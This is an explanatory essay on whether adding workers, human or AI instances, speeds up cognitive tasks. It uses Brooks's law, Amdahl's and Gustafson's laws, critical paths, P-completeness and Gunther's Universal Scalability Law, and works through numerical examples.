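# Brooks's law and Amdahl's law as limits on adding workers to cognitive tasks

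## What the two laws say and what they are asked to settle

Brooks's law and Amdahl's law are claims about what happens to a job when more workers join it. Brooks's law, from software management, is that adding people to a late project makes it later. Amdahl's law, from computer design, is that the steps of a job that have to run one after another limit how much faster the whole job can finish, however many processors share the rest. Both laws came out of the large-computer industry of the 1960s, and people now apply them to many other kinds of work, including work that AI systems do.

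AI has made an old management topic urgent again, because a company that has trained a model can run many copies of it at once and divide a task among them. Each running copy with its own working context is called an AI instance. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) notes that several leading laboratories already let users put a team of instances to work on one piece of software. The paper opens by quoting Brooks's law and uses Amdahl's formula to predict how fast teams of agents will be. An agent is an instance that acts in steps with tools, for example to edit files or run tests. Both laws concern anyone or anything with a share of a task, so "worker" here means a person or an AI instance, and n is the number of workers.

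### Brooks's law

In 1964 Frederick Brooks became manager of Operating System/360 (OS/360), the software for IBM's new family of mainframe computers. At the peak more than 1,000 people worked on it, including clerks, writers and machine operators as well as programmers, and Brooks put the total effort from 1963 through 1966 at probably 5,000 man-years. The system was late, took more memory than planned, cost several times the estimate and did not perform very well until several releases after the first. Brooks left IBM for the University of North Carolina in 1965, and Thomas Watson Jr., then the head of IBM, wanted to know why programming was so hard to manage. Brooks (1975) called *The Mythical Man-Month* a belated answer to Watson's questions.

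The man-month of the title is the unit managers used to price and schedule software. Twelve man-months cost the same whether three people work for four months or twelve people work for one. Brooks argued that the two arrangements do not produce the same progress, because newcomers need training and everyone has to keep in touch with everyone else. He warned that he was "oversimplifying outrageously" when he stated the law: "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later."

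Read literally, Brooks's law applies only to late projects and to people who join partway through. It is not an argument for small teams in general. Brooks calculated that even if people and months were interchangeable, a team of 200 would have needed 25 years to bring OS/360 to the state it had reached. He accepted that large systems need many people, but he objected to the extra work those people create for each other.

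Brooks and his critics disagree about how literally to take even the narrow claim. Brooks stood by it twenty years later as a rough first approximation, while McConnell (1999), in *Brooks' Law Repealed?*, objected that it holds only in the last phase of a project and that most late projects are further from the end than their managers think. Others have applied it well beyond software. Brooks (1995), in *The Mythical Man-Month After 20 Years*, reported letters and citations from lawyers, doctors, psychologists and sociologists, and saw "some truth" in the view that his book is mainly about how people in teams make things. This gives some support for applying the law to research or writing, though Brooks's evidence came from programming.

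### Amdahl's law

Gene Amdahl, also at IBM, defended the single fast processor in a three-page conference paper (Amdahl, 1967). He complained that "prophets" had been announcing for a decade that the single computer had reached its limits and that only linking many computers together could bring real advances.

Amdahl's argument rests on one measurement, that about 40 percent of the instructions executed in production runs went to "data management housekeeping". That share had hardly changed in ten years. Amdahl thought a special-purpose machine might halve it, but that nobody was likely to cut it to a third of its level. The housekeeping also appeared to be sequential, so extra processors could not share it. Halving it would leave a fifth of the work sequential, which limits the speedup to five times. Cutting it to a third would leave a little over an eighth, which limits the speedup to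 a little over seven times. Amdahl concluded that housekeeping alone caps the gain at five to seven times, and that effort spent on parallel processing "is wasted" unless sequential processing speeds up by nearly as much.

Amdahl's paper contains no equation. The formula that now carries his name is a later statement of his argument, and under it, a job that is half sequential can never run more than twice as fast. In *Compilers and More*, Wolfe (2015), a compiler engineer at the chipmaker NVIDIA, thought Amdahl's 40 percent estimate of the sequential share much too conservative, since programmers have learned to write highly parallel programs and much larger speedups are now common. Although the estimate is outdated, the logic of the limit still holds.

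Wolfe also warns against the common mistake of treating Amdahl's law as a forecast of performance. The law sets an upper limit on a system's speed, and it assumes that starting, synchronising and communicating between processors add no overhead. Amdahl knew that they do, and the same paper estimates a loss that the law as usually stated leaves out. Two processors sharing one memory would need about 2.2 times the hardware of one and deliver about 1.8 times the performance, because they would get in each other's way when both needed the same part of the memory.

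Amdahl's law limits the gain from adding workers even when they coordinate perfectly. Under it, the thousandth worker may be nearly useless but does no harm. Brooks's law is about imperfect coordination, where one more worker can slow the work down. A single model can include both laws. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a paper on training AI agents with collective rewards, takes Amdahl's result as the best case for an organisation of agents, then accounts for the time agents spend communicating and the work they duplicate or spoil. If the delay from coordination is as large as the part of the job that agents can divide, an organisation of any size is no faster than a single agent.

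### One report, several writers

An ordinary piece of desk work shows how the parts fit together. Suppose that one person can write a long report in 20 working days: 2 days to settle the question and the outline, 15 days to research and draft five chapters at 3 days each, and 3 days to turn the drafts into one argument and edit them. (The figures are invented, but nothing depends on their being exact.)

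Different people can draft different chapters, but only once the outline exists, and editing the whole has to wait until the chapters are drafted. Drafting takes 15 of the 20 days, so the parallel fraction of the job is p = 0.75. The remaining quarter, 1 − p, is the serial fraction. Five writers who need no discussion finish in 2 + 3 + 3 = 8 days, counting the outline, drafting and editing in turn. Speedup, written S(n), is the time one worker needs divided by the time n workers need, so here S(5) = 20/8 = 2.5. If the drafting could be divided among ever more writers, the total time would approach 5 days and the speedup would approach its upper limit of 4.

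Real chapters cannot be divided that finely, so the critical path also matters. This is the longest chain of steps in which each must wait for the one before it. If a chapter is the smallest unit of work, a sixth writer has nothing to do, and the critical path takes 8 days, running from the outline through one chapter to the edit. If chapter 4 also depends on the findings of chapter 3, the amount of work stays the same, but the critical path grows to 11 days and adding writers cannot shorten it.

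So far the example has assumed that the writers spend no time coordinating. Actual writers have to agree on terms, ask each other what chapter 2 will cover, wait for answers, and fix contradictions between their drafts. Coordination cost is the work spent on dividing, communicating, waiting for and merging the contributions of several workers. If it adds two and a half days to the schedule, the five writers finish in 10.5 days and the speedup drops to 1.9. By the reasoning in *Avalon-M1*, if it added 15 days, no team of any size would be faster than the lone writer.

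Brooks's law also depends on ramp-up, the period in which a new worker learns the job and takes time from those who already know it. Suppose the lone writer is behind schedule. On day 14 three chapters are done, two remain, and the report will be ready on day 23. A second writer arrives to take one of the two chapters. The first writer spends two days explaining the project, the newcomer takes four days to write the chapter instead of three, and the edit takes an extra day because the new chapter doesn't quite match the others. The report is ready on day 24, a day later than if the first writer had continued alone. Without these delays, it would have been ready on day 20. Adding the second writer earlier would have helped. If the newcomer had joined just after the outline, on a report that was running to plan, the report would have been ready on day 17 instead of day 20, even with the same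 delays.

OS/360 had a writing job much like this one, which was to produce the external specifications that describe the system as its users see it. The manager of 10 architects told Brooks that they could do it well in ten months, three more than the schedule allowed. Another manager had 150 programmers who would otherwise sit idle, and promised that they would finish on time. Brooks gave the job to the 150. They finished three months late, about when the architects would have, and the result was much worse. Brooks guessed that its lack of a consistent design added a year to debugging. This is one manager's recollection, and the architects never did the work for comparison. Brooks concluded that even when a large team makes the design, one or two people must write it down so that the many small decisions agree. He states this rule in *Propositions of The Mythical Man-Month*, the outline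 he added to the 1995 edition.

### Speed, throughput and depth

"Do more workers help?" combines three questions that can have different answers, and much disagreement about AI instances comes from confusing them.

Speed concerns how much sooner a given job is finished. S(n) measures this, and it is the quantity in both laws.

Throughput is how much work of a given difficulty gets finished per unit of time. If the five writers each write a separate report, they will have five reports after 20 days. Working as a team on one report at a time, at 8 days each, they would have finished two and been halfway through a third. Working separately doubles the output and requires no coordination, though the team could recover some of the difference by having idle writers start the next report early. The drawback of working separately is that readers see nothing until day 20. Neither law rules out this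 sort of gain. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), a paper on how much human effort AI-assisted work still needs, says that even where AI agents cannot finish a fixed problem any faster, they can still get through more routine problems in the same time.

In a related case, a single job grows with the staff. Wolfe gives the example of the daily weather forecast, which has to be ready within two to four hours. Forecasters with a faster computer use that time to compute a more precise forecast, rather than publishing the same one earlier. This is in a sense a harder problem, but the extra work is of a kind that the forecasters already know how to do.

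Depth is how hard a problem a worker or group can solve at all. Suppose the report is an inquiry into why a bridge collapsed, and the explanation requires an idea that none of the five writers has had. They will produce five competent chapters, or five competent reports, and the collapse may remain unexplained. The two laws give little guidance here because the speedup S(n) is the time one worker needs divided by the time n workers need. If one worker would never finish, there is no such time to divide, so the speedup is undefined.

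More workers might still help. Wolfe describes two people searching a telephone book for a particular number, one starting at the front and the other in the middle. On average they take half as long as one person, and sometimes the second finds the number at once. Many research problems are partly like this, and extra searchers are useful for them. The telephone book is an easy case, though, because either person will recognise the right number on seeing it. A group may also be able to solve harder problems because its members know different things or catch each other's mistakes, though this benefit is less obvious when the members are copies of one model. Measurements of speed or throughput do not settle how often any of this lets a group solve problems that none of its members could solve alone, which is an empirical question.

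### The positions

Four views recur in arguments about very large numbers of AI instances. Some of them are about different questions, so they conflict less than they seem to.

- The task itself sets a ceiling: some steps have to wait for others, and beyond a certain number extra workers have almost nothing useful to do.
- Coordination makes extra workers costly and sometimes harmful, so that a group can fall far short of the ceiling or even finish after a smaller group.
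- Copies of an AI escape most of this, because a new copy starts out with what the original knows and can exchange information with the others much faster than people can.
- Copies add volume but not depth: a million instances of a model may clear a million routine jobs and all get stuck on the same hard one.

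## The case that steps which must wait set a ceiling

The view that the task itself sets a ceiling starts from a short piece of algebra. Let the whole job take one worker one unit of time. When n workers do it, the serial fraction still takes 1 − p, while the parallel fraction, split evenly, takes p/n. The new total is (1 − p) + p/n, and the speedup is therefore

S(n) = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n).

Adding workers shrinks p/n towards zero but leaves 1 − p unchanged. The denominator therefore always stays above 1 − p, and the speedup stays below 1/(1 − p).

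If 95 percent of a job can be done in parallel, ten workers need 0.05 + 0.095 = 0.145 of the time one worker would take, a speedup of 6.9. A hundred workers get a speedup of 16.8, a thousand get 19.6, and no number of workers gets more than 20. Nineteen workers already reach half that ceiling, because the serial steps and the shared work then each take 5 percent of the original time. Going from a hundred workers to a thousand adds less than 3 to the speedup. Mieczkowski and colleagues use the same 95 percent example and write that thousands of workers can contribute before the gains level off, which is true only in the sense that each added worker still helps slightly.

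When a team is large, small changes in the serial share have a large effect on the speedup. With 1,024 workers, the speedup is at most 91 if the serial share is 1 percent and at most 24 if it is 4 percent. On the 95 percent job, a manager who doubles the team from 100 workers to 200 raises the speedup from 16.8 to 18.3. If the manager instead divides enough of the serial work among the original 100 workers to raise p to 0.98, the speedup reaches 33.6.

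### From a fraction to a map of steps

A single fraction describes a job only crudely, because few jobs divide into one part that everyone can share and another that nobody can. Amdahl similarly objected in the 1960s that real physics problems have irregular boundaries and uneven interiors, and he estimated that such irregularities would cut a parallel machine's performance by a factor of roughly three to ten.

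A fuller description lists every step, how long it takes, and which other steps have to finish first. Two quantities then limit how fast a team can finish. One is the total work W, the time a single worker would need. The other is the length C of the critical path, the longest chain of steps that have to follow one another no matter who does them. In each hour n workers can do at most n hours of work, so they need at least W/n. A team of any size also needs at least C, so the speedup can never exceed W/C.

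A team takes at most twice the best possible time if coordination is free, any worker can take any step, and nobody sits idle while a step is ready to start. Everyone can be busy at once for at most W/n in total. Whenever someone is idle, every step that could start is already under way, so the longest remaining chain is getting shorter, which can go on for at most C. The team therefore finishes within W/n + C, and the best possible time is no shorter than either term.

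Here is a small example. A company's payroll program has paid some people the wrong amount, and someone has to find the cause and repair it. (The hours are invented.)

| Step | Hours | Has to wait for |
|---|---|---|
| A. Reproduce the error | 2 | nothing |
| B. Trace it through the logs | 3 | A |
| C. Review recent changes to the program | 6 | nothing |
| D. Settle on the cause | 2 | B and C |
| E. Write the fix | 3 | D |
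| F. Write a test that catches the error | 2 | A |
| G. Check the fix with the test | 2 | E and F |

One programmer working alone needs 20 hours. The critical path through C, D, E and G takes 13 hours, so the speedup cannot exceed 20/13, or about 1.5. Two programmers reach that limit if one follows the critical path while the other does A, B and F, which leaves nothing useful for a third to do.

Suppose two people now split the slowest step, the review of recent changes, and each spends three hours on it. This shortens the chain through the review by three hours, to 10, but shortens the whole job by only one hour, to 12, because the chain through A and B is now the longest.

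Amdahl's formula can underestimate the speedup from a small team, because it treats the serial part of a task as time when everyone else waits. One of the tasks that Mieczkowski and colleagues gave to teams of AI agents had twenty subtasks, ten in a chain and ten independent, and they assigned it a parallel fraction of 0.5. If all the subtasks take equally long, the formula gives a speedup of 1.33 for two workers and 1.67 for five. But one worker can do the chain while another does the independent subtasks, so two workers can finish in half the time, a speedup of 2. That is also the formula's ceiling for this task, so a team can beat the formula's prediction for its size without exceeding the ceiling.

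### Problems that may have no short path

A job's critical path depends on the method used, and a different method may have a much shorter one. In the school method of adding two long numbers, for example, each column waits for the carry from the column to its right, so a thousand-digit sum takes a thousand steps in sequence. But a worker who sees only one column can already tell whether it will always produce a carry, never produce one, or pass on whatever comes in. Workers can combine two neighbouring columns into a block that behaves in one of the same three ways, then combine pairs of blocks into larger ones, and so on. They can settle every carry in about ten rounds of combining and about ten more to pass the results back. *Parallel Edge Ranking of Trees* (2026) lists binary addition among the problems that parallel circuits can solve in a number of layers that grows only with the logarithm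 of the input's length.

Complexity theorists study which problems have such a shortcut by comparing two classes, P and NC. P contains the yes-or-no problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. NC contains those that a parallel machine with a polynomial number of processors can solve in polylogarithmic time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the logarithm of the input's size. *Lower Bounds for the Distributed Computation of Degeneracy and k-Core* (2026) describes one version of this idealised machine, in which all processors share one memory, and many can read the same place at once but only one can write there. For an input of a million items, the logarithm (to base 2) is about 20, so an NC method might take 20 rounds, or 400 (20 squared),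 where a sequential method takes a million steps.

Every problem in NC is also in P, and the P-complete problems are the candidates for being in P but outside NC. A problem is P-complete if it is in P and every other problem in P can be translated into it using very little memory. The standard example is the circuit value problem, which is to work out the output of a network of logic gates from its inputs. The obvious method evaluates each gate once the gates feeding it are done, so it takes as many rounds as there are gates in the longest chain. An NC method for any P-complete problem would give an NC method for every problem in P.

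Greenlaw, Hoover and Ruzzo (1995), in *Limits to Parallel Computation*, wrote that these problems "all appear to lack highly parallel solutions". The word "appear" is needed because nobody has proved that NC and P differ. The evidence is that researchers have long tried and failed to find such solutions. As *Parallel complexity theory* explains, a few people's failure to parallelise a new problem is poor evidence that nobody can. The evidence is stronger if a translation shows that a fast parallel solution to the new problem would also give one for an old problem that many researchers have failed to parallelise, because their failures then count as evidence too.

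Montealegre and Ríos-Wilson (2026), in *The Two-Dimensional Majority Rule is P-Complete*, give a recent example. Each cell of a square grid whose edges wrap around is in one of two states. At every tick, all cells adopt the majority state of their four neighbours, or keep their own state if there is a tie. The problem is to predict a given cell's state after a given number of ticks. In 1997 Moore conjectured that an efficient parallel method exists. Montealegre and Ríos-Wilson proved that the problem is P-complete by building wires and logic gates out of patterns of cells, so Moore's conjecture is false unless NC equals P. Under a slightly different rule, in which a cell that has switched on can never switch off, an NC method can tell whether a given cell will ever switch on.

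The same example shows that P-completeness implies little about ordinary amounts of help. A grid of 1,000 by 1,000 has a million cells, and a million workers with one cell each could carry out every tick together, about a million times as fast as a lone worker. If NC and P differ, the workers cannot always skip nearly all the ticks. Showing that a task is "inherently sequential" in this sense therefore shows that its critical path cannot become very short, but it may not show whether the first thousand workers would speed up the task.

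The conjecture that NC ≠ P was still open in early December 2026, after a year in which AI systems settled many neighbouring questions. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) has 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science, none of them on NC and P. In November Anthropic and OpenAI both proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP, but according to the blog that carries *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the proof supplies no technique for separating the traditional classes. Trusted conjectures can also turn out false. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, recounts that the two companies had recently refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how hard certain puzzles are. The refutation lowered Aaronson's confidence in P ≠ NP from 97 to 95 percent, and the proof of VP ≠ VNP then raised it to 96. It would be reasonable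 to treat NC ≠ P as probable but unproved too.

### Gustafson's reply

The best-known reply to Amdahl is Gustafson's *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (1988), which accepts the formula but disputes measuring speedup on a problem of fixed size. It reports on three programs that Sandia National Laboratories ran on a machine with 1,024 processors to calculate the stress in a beam, the motion of surface waves and the unstable flow of a fluid. Their serial shares were between 0.4 and 0.8 percent, for which Amdahl's formula gives speedups of roughly 110 to 200. Gustafson and his colleagues got speedups of 1,016 to 1,021.

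They did so by giving the larger machine a larger problem. Gustafson argued that outside academic research, hardly anyone runs the same problem on more and more processors. People instead use finer grids or more time steps until the run fills the time they have, as they do for the daily weather forecast. In the Sandia programs, almost all the extra work was parallel, while loading the program and other serial steps took about as long as before.

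Gustafson's formula therefore starts from the parallel run, in which n workers finish in one unit of time. A share s′ of that time goes to serial steps and the rest to parallel work. A single worker would have to do the parallel work of all n workers in turn, so the same job would take s′ + (1 − s′)n units. This is also the speedup, because the parallel run took one unit. It rises in a straight line with n and has no ceiling.

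Newspapers reported the Sandia result as a breakthrough, and *Speeding Up Parallel Processing* (1988) criticized their articles for suggesting that someone had disproved Amdahl's law. The result did not disprove the law. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* points out that Gustafson measured his serial percentage against the time of the parallel run, so it is a different quantity from Amdahl's.

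A law firm has 38 boxes of documents to search for a court case. One lawyer would need 40 days: one to decide what counts as relevant, 38 to search the boxes, and one to reconcile doubtful cases. Only the search, 95 percent of the work, can be done in parallel. A hundred lawyers who can divide the boxes as finely as they like would finish the job in 2.38 days, a speedup of 16.8.

Suppose the firm has 3,800 boxes and is willing to wait the full 40 days. The hundred lawyers spend two days on the serial steps and 38 days reading. One lawyer would need 3,802 days, so the speedup is 95. The serial steps are now only 0.05 percent of the work, so Amdahl's formula also gives 95. Gustafson's reply works here because the firm has many similar boxes and a use for all of them.

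If the court wants the original 38 boxes by tomorrow evening, no number of lawyers can meet the deadline, because the two days of serial work remain. Reviewing extra boxes would raise the scaled speedup but would not produce the answer any sooner.

The reply also depends on the serial steps staying the same length as the job grows, because the ceiling returns if part of the serial work grows in proportion to the job. Gustafson found that the serial steps stayed roughly the same length in three physics programs, but in the law firm they probably would not, since more boxes produce more doubtful cases. If one person has to reconcile all of those cases, and needs a day for every 38 boxes, a hundred lawyers get through about 1,070 boxes in 40 days. Their speedup is 28 instead of 95, and adding more lawyers could not raise it above about 38.

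Doing more work also does not necessarily improve the result proportionally. The arithmetic needed to solve a dense system of equations grows with the cube of the number of unknowns. A hundred perfectly efficient processors do a hundred times as much arithmetic as one processor in the same time, but they can solve for only 4.6 times as many unknowns.

Gustafson's picture fits some recent AI work well. In October 2026 OpenAI released 372 results on open problems, mostly in mathematics. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports the company's claim that a single agent produced almost all of them, each from a single prompt. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, note that OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems and that each result took on average about three hours of ordinary computing for a paid chatbot. Jobs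 like these need almost no sharing of work, so running more of them at once raises throughput almost in proportion, though no single proof arrives sooner.

### From computers to thinking

Amdahl could count the instructions a computer executed, but nobody has a comparable count for writing a legal opinion or finding a proof. Researchers who apply his formula to cognitive work usually choose the parallel fraction or infer it. Mieczkowski and colleagues chose theirs by deciding how many subtasks would depend on each other. That was a sensible way to test whether speedup rises with the parallel fraction, which it did, but the result doesn't show what the fraction is in work not designed for an experiment.

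Lin, Pao and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Native Computing Architecture*, propose an Amdahl-style rule for the speedup of AI agents and describe it as a back-of-envelope model, not a validated law. They also complain that studies in this area tend to work backwards from results to parameters. Suppose five workers finish a job twice as fast as one. Solving the formula for p, the share of the work that can be done in parallel, gives 0.625 and a maximum speedup of 2.7. But the workers may have lost the time to meetings, or one of them may have been slow, and then neither number describes the task. A real test would estimate p from a team of five and use it to predict the speedup of a team of fifty. Anyone who uses Amdahl's law to argue against forecasts of very fast AI progress needs a serial fraction for research, and has the same difficulty estimating it.

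The fraction also depends on how people split the task. The payroll repair had a ceiling of 1.5 with one reviewer and 1.7 with two. The team can raise the speedup further by having three more programmers each write a fix for one of the three most likely causes while the diagnosis is still under way. If one of the guesses is right, the team discards the other two fixes, and writing the fix is no longer on the critical path. Six people can then finish in 9 hours, a speedup of 2.2, though they do 26 hours of work instead of 20. If none is right, the repair takes 12 hours again and all three fixes are wasted. Extra workers can therefore save time by guessing, and the amount saved depends on how good the guesses are.

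Amdahl expected people to get round bottlenecks too. He remarked that designers had overcome one obstacle after another, but that if the remaining ones were easy, "they would not have been left as bottlenecks". He preferred a faster processor to a second one. By a rule of thumb of the time, performance rose with the square of cost, so doubling the hardware in a single machine would give four times the performance. Whether or not that rule still holds, a faster worker also shortens the serial steps, which adding workers does not do.

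Some waiting does not depend on how people or machines think. If a trial has to follow patients for six months, the critical path is at least six months long. Redesign can still save some time, for instance by testing several doses at once. Arguments for a low ceiling are strongest for this kind of step and weaker for steps that look serial only because one person has always done them in that order, as the example of addition shows.

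### Independent attempts

Search seems to benefit most from having many workers. If n workers evenly divide a list, such as a telephone book, they can search it in about 1/n of the time one worker would need.

The speedup can sometimes be more than proportional to the number of workers. Suppose that half of the possible approaches to a problem lead to a solution in one day, the other half take 99 days, and nobody can tell which are which in advance. A worker who picks an approach at random and sticks to it needs 50 days on average. Ten workers who pick independently, and stop as soon as one of them succeeds, take 99 days only if all ten pick a slow approach, which happens once in 1,024 times. They need 1.1 days on average, which makes the search about 46 times as fast.

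This comparison overstates the team's advantage, though, because the lone worker stuck with one approach. Someone who drops an approach after a day and tries another needs two days on average, so the team of ten is only about twice as fast. More generally, one worker can take turns among the ten approaches a team would try, and will need at most ten times as long as the team. If switching takes no time or effort, a team's average speedup over a lone worker who uses the best strategy therefore cannot exceed the number of people on the team. The speedup can be larger when switching is slow or difficult, for example if each approach takes weeks to get into or a worker cannot keep ten of them in mind. That seems common enough in research, but how common is an empirical question.

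This assumes the attempts are independent. If every attempt has its own 1 percent chance of success, at least one of a hundred attempts will succeed 63 percent of the time. But a 1 percent success rate can also mean that the worker reliably solves one problem in a hundred and always fails on the rest. A hundred attempts at a randomly chosen problem then have the same 1 percent chance of success as a single attempt. The success rate averaged over many problems is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires repeated attempts at the same problem.

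Someone also has to recognise the successful attempt. Leech and colleagues counted complete proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, for 42 percent of OpenAI's results. These checks can run in parallel. But if one expert has to spend an hour reading each candidate, a thousand candidates add a thousand hours of serial work.

Some searches are too large for any number of workers to matter. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying every group of 300, and with three billion users, the number of groups has more than 2,000 digits. If a million workers split the groups evenly, the number each had to check would be only six digits shorter.

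## The case that added people can slow a project down

Under Amdahl's formula, an extra worker may not help but can't slow the work down. Brooks gave three reasons for doubting extra staff, and the first, that some tasks can't be divided, also shows only that extra workers may not help. A pregnancy takes nine months however many women are assigned to it, and Brooks thought many software tasks are similar because debugging is sequential. His rule of thumb gave a third of the schedule to planning, a sixth to coding and half to testing. Extra people could therefore shorten the schedule by at most half if they couldn't share any of the testing, and by at most a sixth if they sped up only the coding.

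The second reason is that newcomers have to learn the technology, the goals, the strategy and the plan of work, and the effort of teaching them grows in proportion to their number. In a note to his book, Brooks cites an estimate by Victor Vyssotsky of Bell Telephone Laboratories that a large project can grow its staff by about 30 percent a year. Vyssotsky thought that faster growth strains the informal structure through which people find out what they need to know.

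Communication is the third reason, and Brooks considered it worse than training. If each part of a task must be separately coordinated with every other part, n workers form n(n − 1)/2 pairs that need to communicate. Two people make one pair, ten make 45 and fifteen make 105, so a team that grows by half more than doubles its pairs. Meetings of three or more people add to this work. Brooks believed that in software the effort of communicating soon outweighs the time saved by dividing the work.

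### A job of 12 person-months

Brooks illustrated the law with a job that a manager estimates at 12 person-months and gives to three people for four months. They should reach a milestone at the end of each month, but the first takes them two months. If the manager underestimated only the first part, 9 person-months of work remain, and the three people will finish at the end of month five.

To finish on time, the manager adds two people. One of the three experienced workers spends month three training them, so the other two complete 2 person-months of work, leaving 7. The five trained people need another 1.4 months to finish. Counting only the time lost to training, the project ends after 4.4 months, which is past the deadline but more than two weeks sooner than the original team would have finished.

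Brooks nevertheless wrote that the product would be just as late as if nobody had joined. He reasoned that the manager has to divide the work again, from three parts into five, which wastes some finished work and lengthens the final testing. For the end to slip back to month five, these effects, for which Brooks gave no figure, would have to add 3 person-months, a quarter of the original estimate. Twenty years later he wrote that he had often found redividing the work far from trivial, and that simulations of his law had left it out.

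Brooks left a harder version to the reader. Suppose the whole estimate was too low by half, so 18 person-months remain after month two. Three people would finish at the end of month eight. If the manager adds six people and the original three spend all of month three training them, the nine can finish the 18 person-months by the end of month five. Redividing the work and extra testing would have to add more than 27 person-months to delay the project past month eight, and the entire job, correctly estimated, is only 24. Brooks had no doubt that the larger team would finish later, but he was picturing a manager who adds more people each time a milestone slips. By his own figures, a single round of hiring would probably make the project finish earlier.

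### When ramp-up pays for itself

How much a project loses to ramp-up depends on how much work is left. Suppose five people join a team of ten. For the first four weeks, each newcomer produces nothing and takes up half of an experienced person's time. After that, each newcomer is as productive as anyone else.

If the team of ten has ten weeks left when five people join, 100 person-weeks of work remain. During the four-week ramp-up, the team works at the strength of 7.5 people and completes 30 person-weeks. The fifteen people then finish the other 70 in 4.7 weeks, so the project ends after 8.7 weeks instead of ten. If the team has only four weeks left when the five join, 40 person-weeks remain. The team completes 30 during ramp-up and needs another 0.7 weeks for the last ten, so the project ends after 4.7 weeks instead of four.

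The break-even point is six weeks. Each newcomer takes up two person-weeks of an experienced colleague's time, then makes up for that loss at one person-week per week after week four. In general, if ramp-up lasts r weeks and each newcomer takes up a share t of an experienced person's time during it, adding people increases the total work done when more than r(1 + t) weeks remain. The break-even point doesn't depend on the size of the team or the number of newcomers, provided there are enough experienced people to teach them. If ramp-up takes three months instead of four weeks, the break-even point moves to four and a half months.

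The five newcomers can delay this project by at most one week, if they arrive three weeks before the end, but they save almost seven weeks if they arrive with 26 weeks to go. Adding them always costs more, however, because the project pays for 30 extra person-weeks and ends up with the same product.

Communication further reduces the benefit of adding people, because it continues to take time after ramp-up. If coordination reduces the output of fifteen people to that of twelve, the break-even point moves from six weeks to nine. If it reduces their output to that of ten, they never make up the work lost during ramp-up.

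### A formula with a peak

Neil Gunther, who analyses the performance of computer systems, put the cost of dealing in pairs into a formula that extends Amdahl's. He first published it in 1993 as the "super serial" model, according to Performance Dynamics' *How to Quantify Scalability*, and later called it the Universal Scalability Law:

S(n) = n / (1 + a(n − 1) + b·n(n − 1)).

The constant a measures contention, the time workers lose waiting for something only one of them can use at a time. Gunther (2008), in *A General Theory of Computational Scalability Based on Rational Functions*, compares it to a factory with one repairman, where broken machines wait their turn. If b is zero, the formula reduces to Amdahl's law and a is the serial fraction, 1 − p.

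The constant b measures coherency, the work of keeping everyone's version of shared information consistent. Processors with their own copies of the same data have to exchange updates, and people working on the same plan have to tell each other what they have changed. Gunther's examples of computing jobs that don't need this work include parallel text search and read-only database queries. Reservation systems do need it, because each booking changes what everyone else can book.

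If a = 0.05, b = 0.001 and one worker would need 1,000 hours to do the job, the formula describes 50 hours of serial work, 950 hours that the workers divide equally, and one hour that each worker must spend with every other worker.

| Workers | Serial work (hours) | Share of divided work (hours) | Time with other workers (hours) | Total (hours) | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 950 | 0 | 1,000 | 1 |
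| 10 | 50 | 95 | 9 | 154 | 6.5 |
| 31 | 50 | 30.6 | 30 | 110.6 | 9.0 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.5 | 99 | 158.5 | 6.3 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 1.0 | 999 | 1,050 | 0.95 |

A hundred workers are slower than ten here, and a thousand are slower than one. Under Amdahl's formula alone, a hundred workers would be 16.8 times as fast as one.

Dividing the formula's denominator by n gives the time the job takes as a fraction of one worker's time: a + (1 − a)/n + b(n − 1). Adding one worker reduces the middle term by about (1 − a)/n² and increases the last by b. These effects balance at the peak, where n = √((1 − a)/b). In this case n is 30.8, so the best whole number of workers is 31. Because of the square root, doubling the best team size requires cutting the overhead per pair to a quarter.

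Gunther likens the last term to Brooks's law, with people in place of processors. An article on Web Performance Calendar compares it to a kitchen where the meal is late and adding cooks makes it later. The article also says that if a system's output falls as it grows, there must be some exchange between pairs within it. That inference seems too strong for people. Gunther also lists a case where any processor can broadcast a request and all the others must stop to respond. An office where everyone occasionally sends a question to the whole staff would produce the same curve, even if no two people ever talked privately.

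Gunther's comparison with people is an analogy, and he offers no data on human teams. Using the formula for a software project would require estimating a and b by watching teams of different sizes do similar work. The formula also leaves out ramp-up, so it addresses how large a team should be but not what happens when people join late, which is the subject of Brooks's law. With these values of a and b, a project with ten people would have gone faster if it had started with twenty, but it might still lose time if the other ten arrived in the last month.

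### McConnell's critique

McConnell had repeated Brooks's law to colleagues for years before deciding it was wrong. His article describes a typical project with a 12-month schedule. In month 9 the developers believe they are 75 percent done and talk the manager out of adding people. In month 11 the manager adds two anyway and promises the product for month 14. It comes out in month 16 with features missing, and the developers blame the manager for ignoring Brooks.

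But nobody knows when the project would have ended without the two newcomers. McConnell cites a survey by the Standish Group, a research firm, in which business software projects overran their schedules by 120 percent on average. At that rate a 12-month plan takes more than 26 months, and month 16 is early. He accepts that adding people near the end of a project does harm, but managers are bad at recognizing when the end is near, since most teams think they are 90 percent done throughout the second half of a project.

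In the ramp-up calculation, adding five people to a project with three weeks left delays it by a week, so the manager is right to refuse them. If the three weeks turn out to be six months, which McConnell thinks is common, the project finishes almost seven weeks later without them than it would have with them. A manager who can't tell which is true has some reason to hire, at least if ramp-up is the main way new people slow the project.

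McConnell also calls Brooks's month of training "absurdly conservative", since three people can hardly do enough work in two months for a newcomer to need a month to learn it. This objection is probably right, but it weakens Brooks's argument less than it seems to. Even with a month of training, the project in Brooks's example would finish early if training were the only delay. It finishes late because the work has to be redivided and tested for longer. McConnell says little about either, except that well-run projects have designs that are easier to divide.

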